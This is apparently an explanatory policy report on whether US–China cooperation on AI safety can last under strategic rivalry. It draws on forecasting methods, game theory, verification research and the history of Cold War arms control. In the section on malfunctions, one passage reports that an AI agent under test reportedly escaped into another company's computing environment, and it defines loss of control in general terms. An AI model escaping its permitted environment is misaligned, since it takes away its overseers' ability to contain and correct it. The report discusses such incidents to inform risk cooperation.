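# Forecasting whether international AI safety cooperation survives strategic competition

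## What would it mean for AI safety cooperation to survive rivalry?

International cooperation on AI safety is joint action by governments to reduce the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It can range from a direct line between two ministries to a treaty with inspectors. World leaders discussed the subject at the first AI Safety Summit, which the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, so even the older arrangements are only a few years old.

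The United States and China matter most to this cooperation, and they are in strategic competition, with each treating the other's gain in power or technology as its own loss. A government in that position may fear a danger and still refuse any arrangement that slows its own laboratories or informs the other side's. On a Monday in November 2026, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips. That Thursday, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A forecast of whether this kind of cooperation will last depends heavily on what "cooperation" and "last" mean.

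### Frontier AI and the dangers states share

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can do many kinds of work, such as writing text and code, producing images or operating a computer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific synthesis that the Bletchley summit set in motion, covered evidence up to December 2025. It recorded that in about a year AI agents had gone from reliably finishing some coding tasks of under ten minutes to finishing some that would take a human programmer half an hour. Because the frontier moves this fast, a rule that names particular models becomes outdated within months, and a rule about "the frontier" covers different systems every year.

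The same synthesis sorts the risks of such models into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, used these categories to look for areas where the two governments could cooperate. Xiao is deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

Malicious use covers scams, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Bengio and colleagues include attackers with links to states. Xiao limits the category to non-state actors, such as terrorist organisations and criminal networks, and sees the clearest opportunity for early cooperation there. This limit matters because both governments lose if a terrorist group gets help with a pathogen, but neither will readily give up tools that its own intelligence services use. Rivalry still affects this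 area. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in the remarks that AsiaOne carried, called an American technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

Malfunctions are unintended failures, ranging from faulty code to loss of control, in which AI systems operate beyond anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Xiao cites an incident in which an OpenAI agent under test reportedly escaped into a computing environment of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an openly available Chinese model helped contain the incident. Between rivals, there is the added risk that one side may mistake the other's malfunction for an attack. After a false warning or an unintended cyber action, a distrustful government has little time to work out whether it was an accident or an attack.

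Systemic risks, such as job losses and growing dependence on automated advice, come from the widespread use of AI across society. Xiao thinks these may be the least politically sensitive subjects, and gives child protection and employment as examples. Cooperation on them is easy to start, but governments can also do without it because they can handle much of the problem at home.

This report singles out the United States and China because they are, in Xiao's words, "the world's two leading AI powers", and the gap between them is small. In June 2026, users of the forecasting platform Metaculus expected the American lead at the start of 2027 to be about two months on each of three measures. An agreement that left out one of them would leave much of frontier AI development outside its rules, and its members would bear the burden of restraint while the outsider caught up. Multilateral bodies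 have not solved this problem. The 2026 safety report lists China, but not the United States, among the countries that nominated its expert advisers. The network of government testing bodies that the United States helped launch in November 2024 left out China.

### Four levels of cooperation

States can cooperate more or less deeply, and this report distinguishes four levels. Each higher level requires more from a government and exposes more of its work to a rival.

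Level 1 consists of talks and incident channels. Governments exchange views and warn each other when something goes wrong, without changing how they build or use AI. The main example is the incident channel that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

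At level 2, governments share testing and research. Their technical staff evaluate models together, or at least pool their methods. AI safety institutes do this work. The term here covers any government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, whatever its official name. The example for this level is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which many of these institutes belong to. It began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

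At Level 3, governments make mutual pledges about what they will or will not do, without inspection. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI belongs here because Bessent described no means of checking it.

Level 4 means binding limits with verification, so that each party can check that the other is keeping its commitments. Some nuclear arms treaties reached this level, but no agreement on frontier AI has. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes one that would halt the development of AI far beyond human ability until developers can proceed safely. Political agreement on such limits is some way off. Euronews summarized the American and Chinese leaders' positions on 19 November 2026 in the headline *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

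Specialists disagree about which level the two governments should aim at. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) call for the two sides to exchange technical practices regularly without trading concessions. They contrast this with the view of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander's model is the 2024 statement in which Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They argue that neither leader's restraint depended on the other's, and that each thought the policy wise for his own country and said so.

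A pledge to do what both sides would have done anyway can last for decades without restraining either of them. Its survival would be weak evidence that a limit on training frontier models could last if it required both sides to give up something they want, so a forecast needs separate odds for each level of cooperation.

### Reaching an agreement, keeping it in force, obeying it

States sometimes reach agreements that never enter into force, leave agreements in force that nobody obeys, and occasionally keep observing terms that have expired. Forecasters need to specify which of these outcomes they are predicting.

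Even the simplest of these outcomes, reaching an agreement, is open to dispute. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reported that the September summit in Washington had ended without a formal AI agreement, although US officials had announced plans for an incident line. A day later, ABC News reported that both governments had agreed to set up the channel. The accounts are compatible because the leaders concluded no formal AI accord, but their governments issued matching statements. Still, someone who had bet on "an AI agreement at the summit" could have argued for either result. Governments can also use the same word to mean different things. *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two official accounts of the May 2026 Beijing summit and found that the governments did not mean the same thing by "stability".

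Whether an agreement stays in force is a legal matter. A treaty usually has an exit clause, which lets a party withdraw after a notice period, so a dated document tends to record its end. Parallel statements have no such clause, and governments can simply stop mentioning them, so no one can say exactly when they ended.

Countries can comply with an agreement only if it sets duties they could breach. The Shenzhen summit produced what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails" for AI, but guardrails are hard to violate if no one has listed them. The incident channel had a similar weakness in mid-November. Public statements did not specify who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

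An agreement has *formal survival* if it is still in force and no main party has left, and *working survival* if the parties still do what they agreed to do.

An agreement can survive formally after it has stopped working. Suppose two rival states agree in 2027 to report serious AI incidents to each other within three days and to hold two joint drills a year. For two years both send reports and attend the drills. In 2029 they quarrel over sanctions, and one state stops reporting while the other cancels the drills. Neither gives notice of withdrawal, because leaving would look bad and staying has no drawback. The agreement is still in force in 2031, so it passes the test of formal survival. But it has failed the test of working survival since 2029, when one state's officials could no longer rely on the other to warn them of an incident.

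International institutions often survive without staying active. Gray (2018), in *Life, Death, or Zombie?*, measured the vitality of international economic organisations from 1950 onwards. About 52% were alive and functioning, about 10% were essentially dead, and nearly 38% were what Gray calls zombies, which still existed but were not truly active. The survival rate is therefore about 90% if zombies are included and 52% if they are not. Neither figure carries over to AI, because economic organisations differ from safety pacts between rivals, but the gap is large enough to justify tracking separately whether cooperation still exists and whether it still functions. To judge whether an institution still functions, Gray suggests in a later policy brief for the United Nations University comparing its meetings and activities with its own past record instead of relying on its reputation.

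### How a forecaster handles the question

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to inform the odds of the current one. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class, so the choice of class strongly affects the forecast. *Death of international organizations* finds that more than one-third of the intergovernmental organisations created since 1815 have died. This is higher than Gray's 10%, but the two studies cover different kinds of organisation over different periods, and bodies founded in the nineteenth century have had longer to die. Hazard rates, which give the chance of ending per year, account for that difference in age.

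A conditional probability is the chance of one event given that another has happened. Cooperation that does not yet exist has to begin before it can survive, so

P(an agreement exists and lasts) = P(governments reach it) × P(it lasts, given that they reach it).

"Will a US–China treaty survive?" could ask for the probability that a treaty is made and lasts, or the probability that it lasts once made, and the two numbers differ widely. A pair of Metaculus questions illustrates this. In December 2024, forecasters answering Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35% chance that the United States and China would sign such a treaty before 2030. Those answering Metaculus' *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* gave only a 20% chance that both would be parties to one in 2030. States normally sign a treaty before they become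 parties to it, so dividing 20 by 35 gives a rough 57% chance that both would be parties in 2030 if both had signed. The same calculation gives 52% for 2035 and 53% for 2040. These estimates are crude because different people may have answered the two questions. The remaining probability also combines treaties that a government signs but never ratifies with treaties that it joins and later leaves.

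Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide whether a forecast question resolves yes or no. A reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten reported estimates from about 80% down to 5% for a question about AI-created songs, depending on how the judges would define them. Definitions matter for treaty questions too. On the prediction market Manifold, the criteria for *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* require serious enforcement and exclude voluntary guidelines. A treaty that only required both countries to report on their largest models might well count as one that "monitors AI development", but it would not meet Manifold's criteria.

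### Four questions with dates

With these tools, we can split the vague question "will cooperation survive?" into four, one for each level. All four run to 31 December 2031, a period of about five years that includes the change of US president due in January 2029.

| Level | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Channel | *Formal version:* On 31 December 2031, will the incident channel agreement of September 2026 still stand, with neither government having announced its end or suspension? *Working version:* In every calendar year from 2027 to 2031, will the two governments hold an official AI dialogue or publicly confirm a test or use of the channel? |
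| 2. Testing | By 31 December 2031, will US and Chinese government bodies have published results of joint tests of frontier AI models in at least two different calendar years? |
| 3. Pledge | On 31 December 2031, will a pledge on the development or military use of frontier AI that both governments have published in writing still stand, with neither having withdrawn it or officially accused the other of breaking it? |
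| 4. Limits | On 31 December 2031, will the United States and China both be parties to a binding agreement, in force, that limits frontier AI development and gives each a means of verification? |

Official public statements by either government settle the forecasting questions, and the criteria have to accept different terms for AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that Trump signed an order in September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence" in American usage, so a text about "super intelligence" or "SI" has to count. Small differences between the two governments' wording can also matter. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions of the September agreement. The American text promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese text "in November 2026", so a meeting in October would have met only the American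 promise.

Recent history shows that whether cooperation counts as surviving can depend on the test. The two governments held official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and then, according to Xiao, held none for more than two years. Under the working version of the channel question, the answer for those talks would have been no by the end of 2025, because no session took place that year. But the answer would have been yes if the question was whether the leaders would agree to revive the dialogue by the end of 2026, since Trump and Xi did so in May 2026.

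The working version is also biased, because governments may use a crisis line without disclosing it. The question would then resolve "no" even though the line was working. The pledge question has the opposite bias, because a state that cheats undetected draws no accusation, so the pledge would appear to have held.

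## Why do rivals cooperate, and what makes them stop?

Rivals cooperate when each expects to do better with an agreement than without one, and stop when one of them expects to gain more by cheating, leaving or racing ahead. Political scientists have worked out this reasoning mainly for arms control, in which states negotiate limits on their weapons. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes the goals of disarmament, stability and advantage over the opponent, and argues that policymakers have historically pursued several of these at once. Two governments may therefore sign the same agreement for incompatible reasons, and one that signed to gain an advantage has less reason to stay once the advantage is gone.

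### The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) begins with a story from Rousseau. A group of hunters can trap a stag if everyone stays at his post. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, he eats rabbit and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers stag, so cooperation is everyone's first choice in this game, known as the stag hunt. It can still fail, because a hunter who suspects someone else will leave has good reason to leave first.

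In the prisoner's dilemma, a player is tempted to defect even when the other is certain to cooperate. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Axelrod, 1984) labels the four payoffs. If one player defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward, and if both defect, each gets P, the punishment. Because T > R > P > S, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so both end up with P although both would have preferred R. In the stag hunt, R is larger than T, so a player who is certain the other will cooperate does better by cooperating too.

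Trust is enough for cooperation in a stag hunt, but players in a prisoner's dilemma also need to expect that defecting will hurt them later. Officials sometimes overlook the option of cooperating. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built one. If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would merely have spent a good deal of money. The memorandum recommended building, without mentioning that both sides could choose not to.

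### How quickly must cheating come to light?

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players have no reason to cooperate if they meet only once or know which round will be their last. In the last round, they have no later rounds to influence, so both defect. Knowing this, they also defect in the round before, and so on back to the start. If they do not know when their dealings will end, each player's choice can influence what the other does later, so cooperating can be in each player's interest.

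To study how cooperation arises, Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play the repeated prisoner's dilemma against each other. Fourteen entries and a random program competed, and the simplest entry, tit for tat, won. It cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won again in a second tournament of 62 entries, although the entrants knew the earlier result. Soldiers in the First World War had followed a similar strategy without a treaty. Units that faced each other for long periods often refrained from shooting to kill, as long as the other side did the same.

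How long can a cheat go undiscovered before cheating pays? Let δ (delta) be the weight that a government gives to the next period's payoff relative to this period's, a number between 0 and 1. It is low if the government is impatient or doubts that the relationship will continue. Let k be the number of periods in which a cheat collects T before the victim finds out and stops cooperating for good. A government that always cooperates with a cooperating partner receives

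R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A cheat receives T for k periods and P ever after, which is worth

T(1 − δ^k)/(1 − δ) + δ^k P/(1 − δ).

Cooperation holds if the cheat's total is no larger. Multiplying both totals by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ^k(T − P), and therefore

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Axelrod gives the case in which the victim responds after one period, so that k = 1.

Take R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9. Permanent cooperation is then worth 30. If T = 5, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Since 0.9^6 is about 0.53 and 0.9^7 about 0.48, the victim must catch the cheat within 6 periods. A cheat who lasts 6 periods collects about 28.7 in total, and one who lasts 7 collects about 30.9. If T = 10, the right-hand side rises to 7/9, or about 0.78. As 0.9^2 is 0.81 and 0.9^3 about 0.73, the victim now has only 2 periods. A large prize for cheating therefore demands fast detection. (S does not enter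 the condition, but with T = 10 it has to be below −4, or the players would do better by taking turns to exploit each other.)

Impatience also shortens the time within which cheating must be discovered for cooperation to hold. With T = 5, a government whose δ is 0.7 will cooperate only if it expects cheating to be discovered within one period. Anything that puts the future of the relationship in doubt has the same effect, which is why Axelrod calls it extraordinarily risky to try to bankrupt a rival. He gives the example of Japan, which attacked Pearl Harbor after American sanctions had persuaded its leaders that waiting would only weaken them further.

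In practice, k lasts until the victim responds, which may be long after it discovers the violation. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the United States is typically reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps complying with agreements long after its opponents have stopped. If that is right, better intelligence will do little to shorten k, and an agreement may remain formally in force for years after it has stopped working.

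Responding promptly is also risky, because the other side may retaliate in turn. When Axelrod reran his first tournament with a 1 per cent chance of misreading each move, tit for tat still came first, but a single misunderstanding could set off a long series of alternating reprisals. He suggests a quick response that is slightly smaller than the provocation. But forgiveness makes cheating harder to deter. The formula assumes that the victim never forgives, whereas a cheat facing tit for tat can alternate between defecting and cooperating. With T = 5 and S = 0, deterring this requires a δ of at least two-thirds, compared with one-half under permanent retaliation.

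### Fear, relative gains and shifts in power

Rivals keep changing each other's payoffs, which the formula treats as fixed. In the security dilemma that Jervis describes, many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could raid any coast and cut off any rival's trade, so Germany had reason to fear it whatever Britain intended. Such fear can weaken an agreement that nobody has broken, as each government comes to see the other's permitted precautions as preparations for an attack.

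The dilemma is milder for states that could survive being cheated, because they can wait for clear evidence. A state that one betrayal would ruin has to act on its first suspicion. Jervis therefore expects more cooperation where being exploited does little harm, exploiting the other side brings little gain, and a breakdown would badly harm both. He also favours inspection and splitting one large exchange into many small ones, so that each side can check the other's conduct before it risks more. But if a breakdown would be so damaging that both governments would rather be exploited, either can blackmail the other by threatening to walk out unless it gets better terms.

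A government can understand the security dilemma and still not know whether its rival is afraid or aggressive. Leaders who overlook the dilemma assume that only an aggressor could object to their weapons, so they mistake a rival's fear for hostility. Jervis points out that British leaders in the 1930s made the opposite mistake by treating Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fair settlement would satisfy.

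Joseph Grieco raised a different problem in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). States, he argued, worry that a partner who gains more from an agreement today will use the difference against them later. He wrote a state's utility as

U = V − s(W − V),

where V is its own payoff, W is the partner's payoff and s is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Applied to the example above, with T = 5, S = 0 and s = 1, this leaves R and P unchanged, because both sides receive the same amount. The temptation rises from 5 to 10, since the cheat also values having left its rival 5 points behind, and the sucker's payoff falls from 0 to −5. Concern about relative position alone has cut the time for catching a cheat from 6 periods to 2.

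Robert Powell replied in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) that Grieco had misidentified why unequal gains obstruct cooperation. In Powell's model, states care only about their own payoffs, but a partner's larger gain becomes dangerous if the partner can use it to win a war. Unequal gains then prevent cooperation when the expected losses from fighting are low enough to make war a real option, and matter much less when those losses are too high. To predict whether an unequal agreement will last, forecasters have to assess whether the side that gains more could use its gain to coerce the other.

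Promises can also fail because power is about to shift. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) explains why a declining state may refuse a bargain that would leave both sides better off. Suppose states A and B share an income of 100 a year. If A fights now, it can expect 50 a year after the costs of war. If it waits until B is stronger, it can expect only 20 a year from fighting, so B will need to offer it no more than that. Even if B gives A the whole 100 this year, A gets only 280 over ten years of peace, compared with 500 if it fights now. B could promise to keep paying 50, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger. The two could still settle if the shift were small. If A could expect 48 a year from fighting later, peace would bring it up to 532 over the ten years.

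The same reasoning applies to an all-out technology race as to a war. It implies that a large, sudden change in relative strength is more dangerous to an agreement than a slow one, even if both governments are honest about their present intentions.

### Inspection that reveals too much

Fast detection would seem to call for inspectors. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why states so seldom let them in. In their model, one state may try to arm in secret, and the other can respond by arming or attacking, or offer a deal. In each period an attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ (lambda), and success is immediately obvious. The other state detects an unsuccessful attempt with probability τ (tau). A deal that relies only on its own intelligence services is possible if

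δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]G ≥ δλD − c.

G is the joint gain from a deal, which the other state can use to reward compliance. D is how much better off a cheating state is if it succeeds in arming than under punishment, and c is the cost of trying to arm. The left side is the reward a cheating state can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

If τ is too low, the state that might arm can admit inspectors to raise it. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned nothing except whether the state was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting cheating was. A rival with perfect monitoring would see any arming begin and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal, so the deal would not make it less secure.

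Real inspectors learn much more, such as where a base is weak or how a leader's guards work. Monitoring therefore has to reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned. If no level of monitoring meets both conditions, the states reach no deal. Coe and Vaynman show in an online appendix that the main results also hold when both sides can arm.

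They compared these predictions with what policymakers believed during three periods of history. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would have exposed the sites and staff that protected Saddam Hussein, while Washington was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could easily count, but not armies or aircraft. Britain resisted inspections that would have shown how depleted its stocks of war material were.

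In the Cold War, most superpower agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor for itself. Inspections became acceptable when negotiators found methods that revealed less. One was a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without disclosing the design of permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these settings account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over two centuries. They conclude that the trade-off between transparency and security explains a large share of all failures to control arms. The individual histories are stronger evidence than this extrapolation, because finding the trade-off in each setting does not show how often it was decisive. Judgements about the trade-off can also change faster than the weapons do. Soviet leaders accepted inspections in the 1980s partly because they decided that their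 military had exaggerated the danger. Later leaders could presumably decide the reverse and refuse inspections again.

### Technology that looks civilian

The technology partly determines how much inspection an agreement needs and how much the inspectors will see. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) rates technologies on two features. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors need to look more closely when military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and each inspection reveals more when the technology is widely used.

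They set out to cover every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era, and identified 24. They excluded components, support systems such as communications, and means of production. Some technologies changed category over time, so there were 29 cases. For each case, they looked at whether states reached an agreement, what monitoring it used and which obstacles the negotiators discussed.

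| Military use easy to distinguish? | Widely integrated? | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | Many agreements, with national intelligence or restricted inspections as the means of checking |
| No | No | 6 | Agreements on nuclear, chemical and early biological technology; none on early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles |
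| No | Yes | 5 | Almost no agreements; the one exception, on biological weapons, has major verification problems |

Space technology moved from the group most favourable to arms control to the least favourable one. In the 1960s, American analysts could easily tell Soviet scientific satellites from orbiting weapons, and the superpowers agreed to keep strategic weapons out of orbit. By the 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and both militaries and civilians used satellites widely. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons between 1978 and 1989 failed. Vaynman and Volpe call the least favourable group the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall into it. They suggest that states in this position regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, although a state can then respond to a violation only after the damage has occurred.

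The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and the most favourable group contains only two cases, so the pattern is more convincing than any exact success rate. The two studies also differ over why the superpowers could limit long-range missiles in the 1970s but not in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellite surveillance. Vaynman and Volpe reply that American intelligence had identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities by 1962. They attribute the change to the missiles, which nobody could confuse with space rockets once they stood in underground silos. Both explanations treat detection as the obstacle, but better sensors alone could solve the problem only if Coe and Vaynman are right.

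Both studies explain why states reach agreements better than they explain how long agreements last. They are still relevant to whether agreements survive, because the conditions that made an agreement possible can change after states sign it. A weapon may become smaller or easier to hide, or spread into civilian industry, until the monitoring that once satisfied both governments is no longer enough.

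### Do institutions keep agreements alive?

Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that institutions can sustain cooperation even among selfish states. Regular meetings, shared rules and reports make agreements easier to negotiate and cheating easier to notice. They also give each government a reputation to lose, because partners in one agreement will remember how it behaved in another. In the repeated game, these effects shorten the delay before cheating is detected (k) and make the punishment worse. Keohane added that institutions are harder to create than to maintain, so they may outlast the balance of power that produced them.

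John Mearsheimer objected in *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the interests of the strongest states and have little influence of their own. He argued that Keohane's theory dealt with cheating but neglected relative gains. He also argued that it drew mainly on economic cooperation, where a cheated state loses money, while in military affairs it may lose a war. Keohane and Lisa Martin answered in 1995 that governments would be unlikely to invest so much in institutions that made no difference.

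If Keohane is right, a body that meets regularly and circulates useful information should keep working for some time after power shifts between its members. If Mearsheimer is right, it should close, or become one of Gray's zombies, soon after its strongest members stop benefiting from it.

### Conditions that favour survival

The theories give forecasters conditions to check before an agreement fails. Some conditions can make up for others. By the repeated-game formula, cooperation can survive slow detection if cheating brings little gain, or a large gain from cheating if detection is very fast. Talks and incident channels need fewer of these conditions than binding limits do, because they restrict less and so there is less to gain by cheating. The governments must also want an agreement. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, puts the question of whether they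 want one ahead of how to enforce it.

| Condition | What to look for | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Breakdown would hurt both sides | Both governments plan and budget as if the shared danger were real | Jervis |
| The victim could recover from cheating | A violation would bring a limited lead, not a decisive one | Jervis |
| Detection and response are fast | Past violations drew an answer before the cheat could profit from them | Axelrod |
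| Both expect a long relationship | The agreement has no fixed final date, and neither side is trying to ruin the other | Axelrod |
| Commitments come in small steps | Each side can check one step before it takes the next | Jervis |
| Unequal gains are not dangerous | The side that gains more cannot use the difference to coerce its partner | Grieco; Powell |
| Power shifts slowly | Neither side expects a sudden, lasting lead | Fearon; Powell |
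| Monitoring is safe | National intelligence is sufficient, or a trusted third party reports only on compliance | Coe and Vaynman |
| Banned activity is easy to recognise | It has visible features that civilian work lacks, and takes place at sites with few other secrets | Vaynman and Volpe |
| The institution stays active | Meetings and reports continue during political quarrels | Keohane; Mearsheimer doubts the effect |

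## How long did Cold War arms control last, and what ended it?

Every treaty that limited the two superpowers' own nuclear weapons has ended. The shortest lasted 5 years and the longest 31. The last, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. Several more modest arrangements from the same decades remain in force, including a direct line between Washington and Moscow and rules for warships that meet at sea.

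The Arms Control Association, a research group in Washington, lists the dates of the main nuclear treaties. *What Stops US and Russia From Stumbling Into War?* (Saradzhyan, 2020) lists the lesser-known agreements on accidents and incidents.

| Agreement | In force from | End | How it ended | Crises it outlived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | August 1963 | None announced | – | 1973 Middle East war; Soviet collapse; Ukraine from 2014 |
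| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1963 | None | – | Vietnam War; Soviet collapse; Ukraine |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | March 1970 | None | North Korea alone announced withdrawal, in 2003 | Soviet collapse; Ukraine |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | May 1972 | None announced | – | Korean airliner shot down, 1983; Crimea, 2014 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | October 1972 | October 1977 | Expiry | 1973 Middle East war |
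| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | October 1972 | June 2002 | US withdrawal | Invasion of Afghanistan, 1979; Soviet collapse |
| Nuclear accident notification convention | October 1986 | None | – | Soviet collapse; Ukraine |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | June 1988 | August 2019 | US withdrawal | Soviet collapse; Kosovo, 1999; Crimea |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty | November 1992 | November 2023 | Russian suspension in 2007, then withdrawal; NATO members suspended in reply | Kosovo |
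| START I | December 1994 | December 2009 | Expiry | Kosovo; end of the ABM Treaty; Georgia, 2008 |
| Open Skies Treaty | January 2002 | November 2020 (US); December 2021 (Russia) | Withdrawals; other members stayed | Georgia; Crimea |
| SORT (Moscow Treaty) | June 2003 | February 2011 | Replacement by New START | Georgia |
| New START | February 2011 | February 2026 | Russian suspension in 2023, then expiry | Crimea; end of the INF Treaty |

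### From the Cuban crisis to the first treaties

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or more. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites this estimate to explain why governments later accepted intrusive inspections. During the crisis, letters between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours to send, decode and translate. The two governments agreed in June 1963 to set up a direct teletype link, which began working on 30 August. They first used it during the Six-Day War of 1967, according to Saradzhyan.

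That same summer, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They did not ban underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. The United States wanted at least seven a year, and the Soviet Union would allow no more than three. Tests above ground scatter debris that other countries can detect from abroad, so that part of the ban could be verified without inspectors. Both superpowers could also comply without giving up testing. They moved their tests underground, and the United States exploded more devices after the treaty than before it.

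The NPT allows five states to keep nuclear weapons and requires every other member to do without them. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both wanted to stop more states from getting the bomb. Its heaviest duty falls on the states without nuclear weapons, which helps explain why neither superpower ever had much reason to leave. The members made the treaty permanent in 1995, but their review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, and those of 2015 and 2022 had also failed over a single regional issue (Goodman, 2026, *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*). International inspections of civilian nuclear sites continue despite these failures.

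### What kept the limits alive

By the early 1970s the Soviet Union had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, and neither side expected to win by building more. The SALT I Interim Agreement of 1972 froze this rough balance at 1,054 land-based missile silos for the United States and 1,618 for the Soviet Union, but the Americans had better bombers, which the agreement didn't cover. China has never been in a comparable position. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have over 5,000. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) gives this gap as the reason Beijing has less motivation to accept limits.

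Each side could also count what the other had. SALT I and the ABM Treaty, which restricted defences against missiles, relied on satellites, and each government promised not to interfere with the other's. The INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, added inspectors. The banned Soviet SS-20 missile looked the same from outside as the permitted SS-25, so the inspectors needed another way to distinguish them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a detector that told the two apart by the neutrons coming from their warheads. New START later combined inspections with the exchange of flight data from up to five missile tests a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

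Many of the limits required little sacrifice. SALT I capped launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted more warheads to each missile. The ABM Treaty restricted defences that few people in either government thought would work, and the one American site it allowed ran at full strength for only a few months in the mid-1970s.

Finally, the main treaties had standing commissions where officials could raise complaints in private. The first dates from 1972, and its hardest case began in 1983, when American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the ABM Treaty did not allow one. The commission never settled the matter. The Soviet Union denied the violation for six years, then admitted it in 1989 under Mikhail Gorbachev and agreed to take the radar down. The treaty survived in the meantime because one radar gave it no decisive lead, which fits Jervis's condition that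 the victim of cheating can recover from it.

### The Joint Verification Experiment

The superpowers also rescued a limit that distrust had stalled. In 1974 they had signed a treaty limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the Hiroshima bomb, but the United States had not ratified it and suspected Soviet cheating. Much of the dispute concerned geology. Shock waves lose less energy in the hard rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan than in the rock under Nevada, so a Soviet test looked larger on a distant seismometer than an equal American one. American officials wanted to measure Soviet tests on site, while Soviet officials preferred to use seismometers.

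In December 1987 the two governments agreed to try both methods together. Experts visited each other's test sites in January 1988, and at the Moscow summit at the end of May the foreign ministers signed detailed rules for one explosion in each country. The planned yield had to be between 100 and 150 kilotons, large enough to test the methods near the treaty limit.

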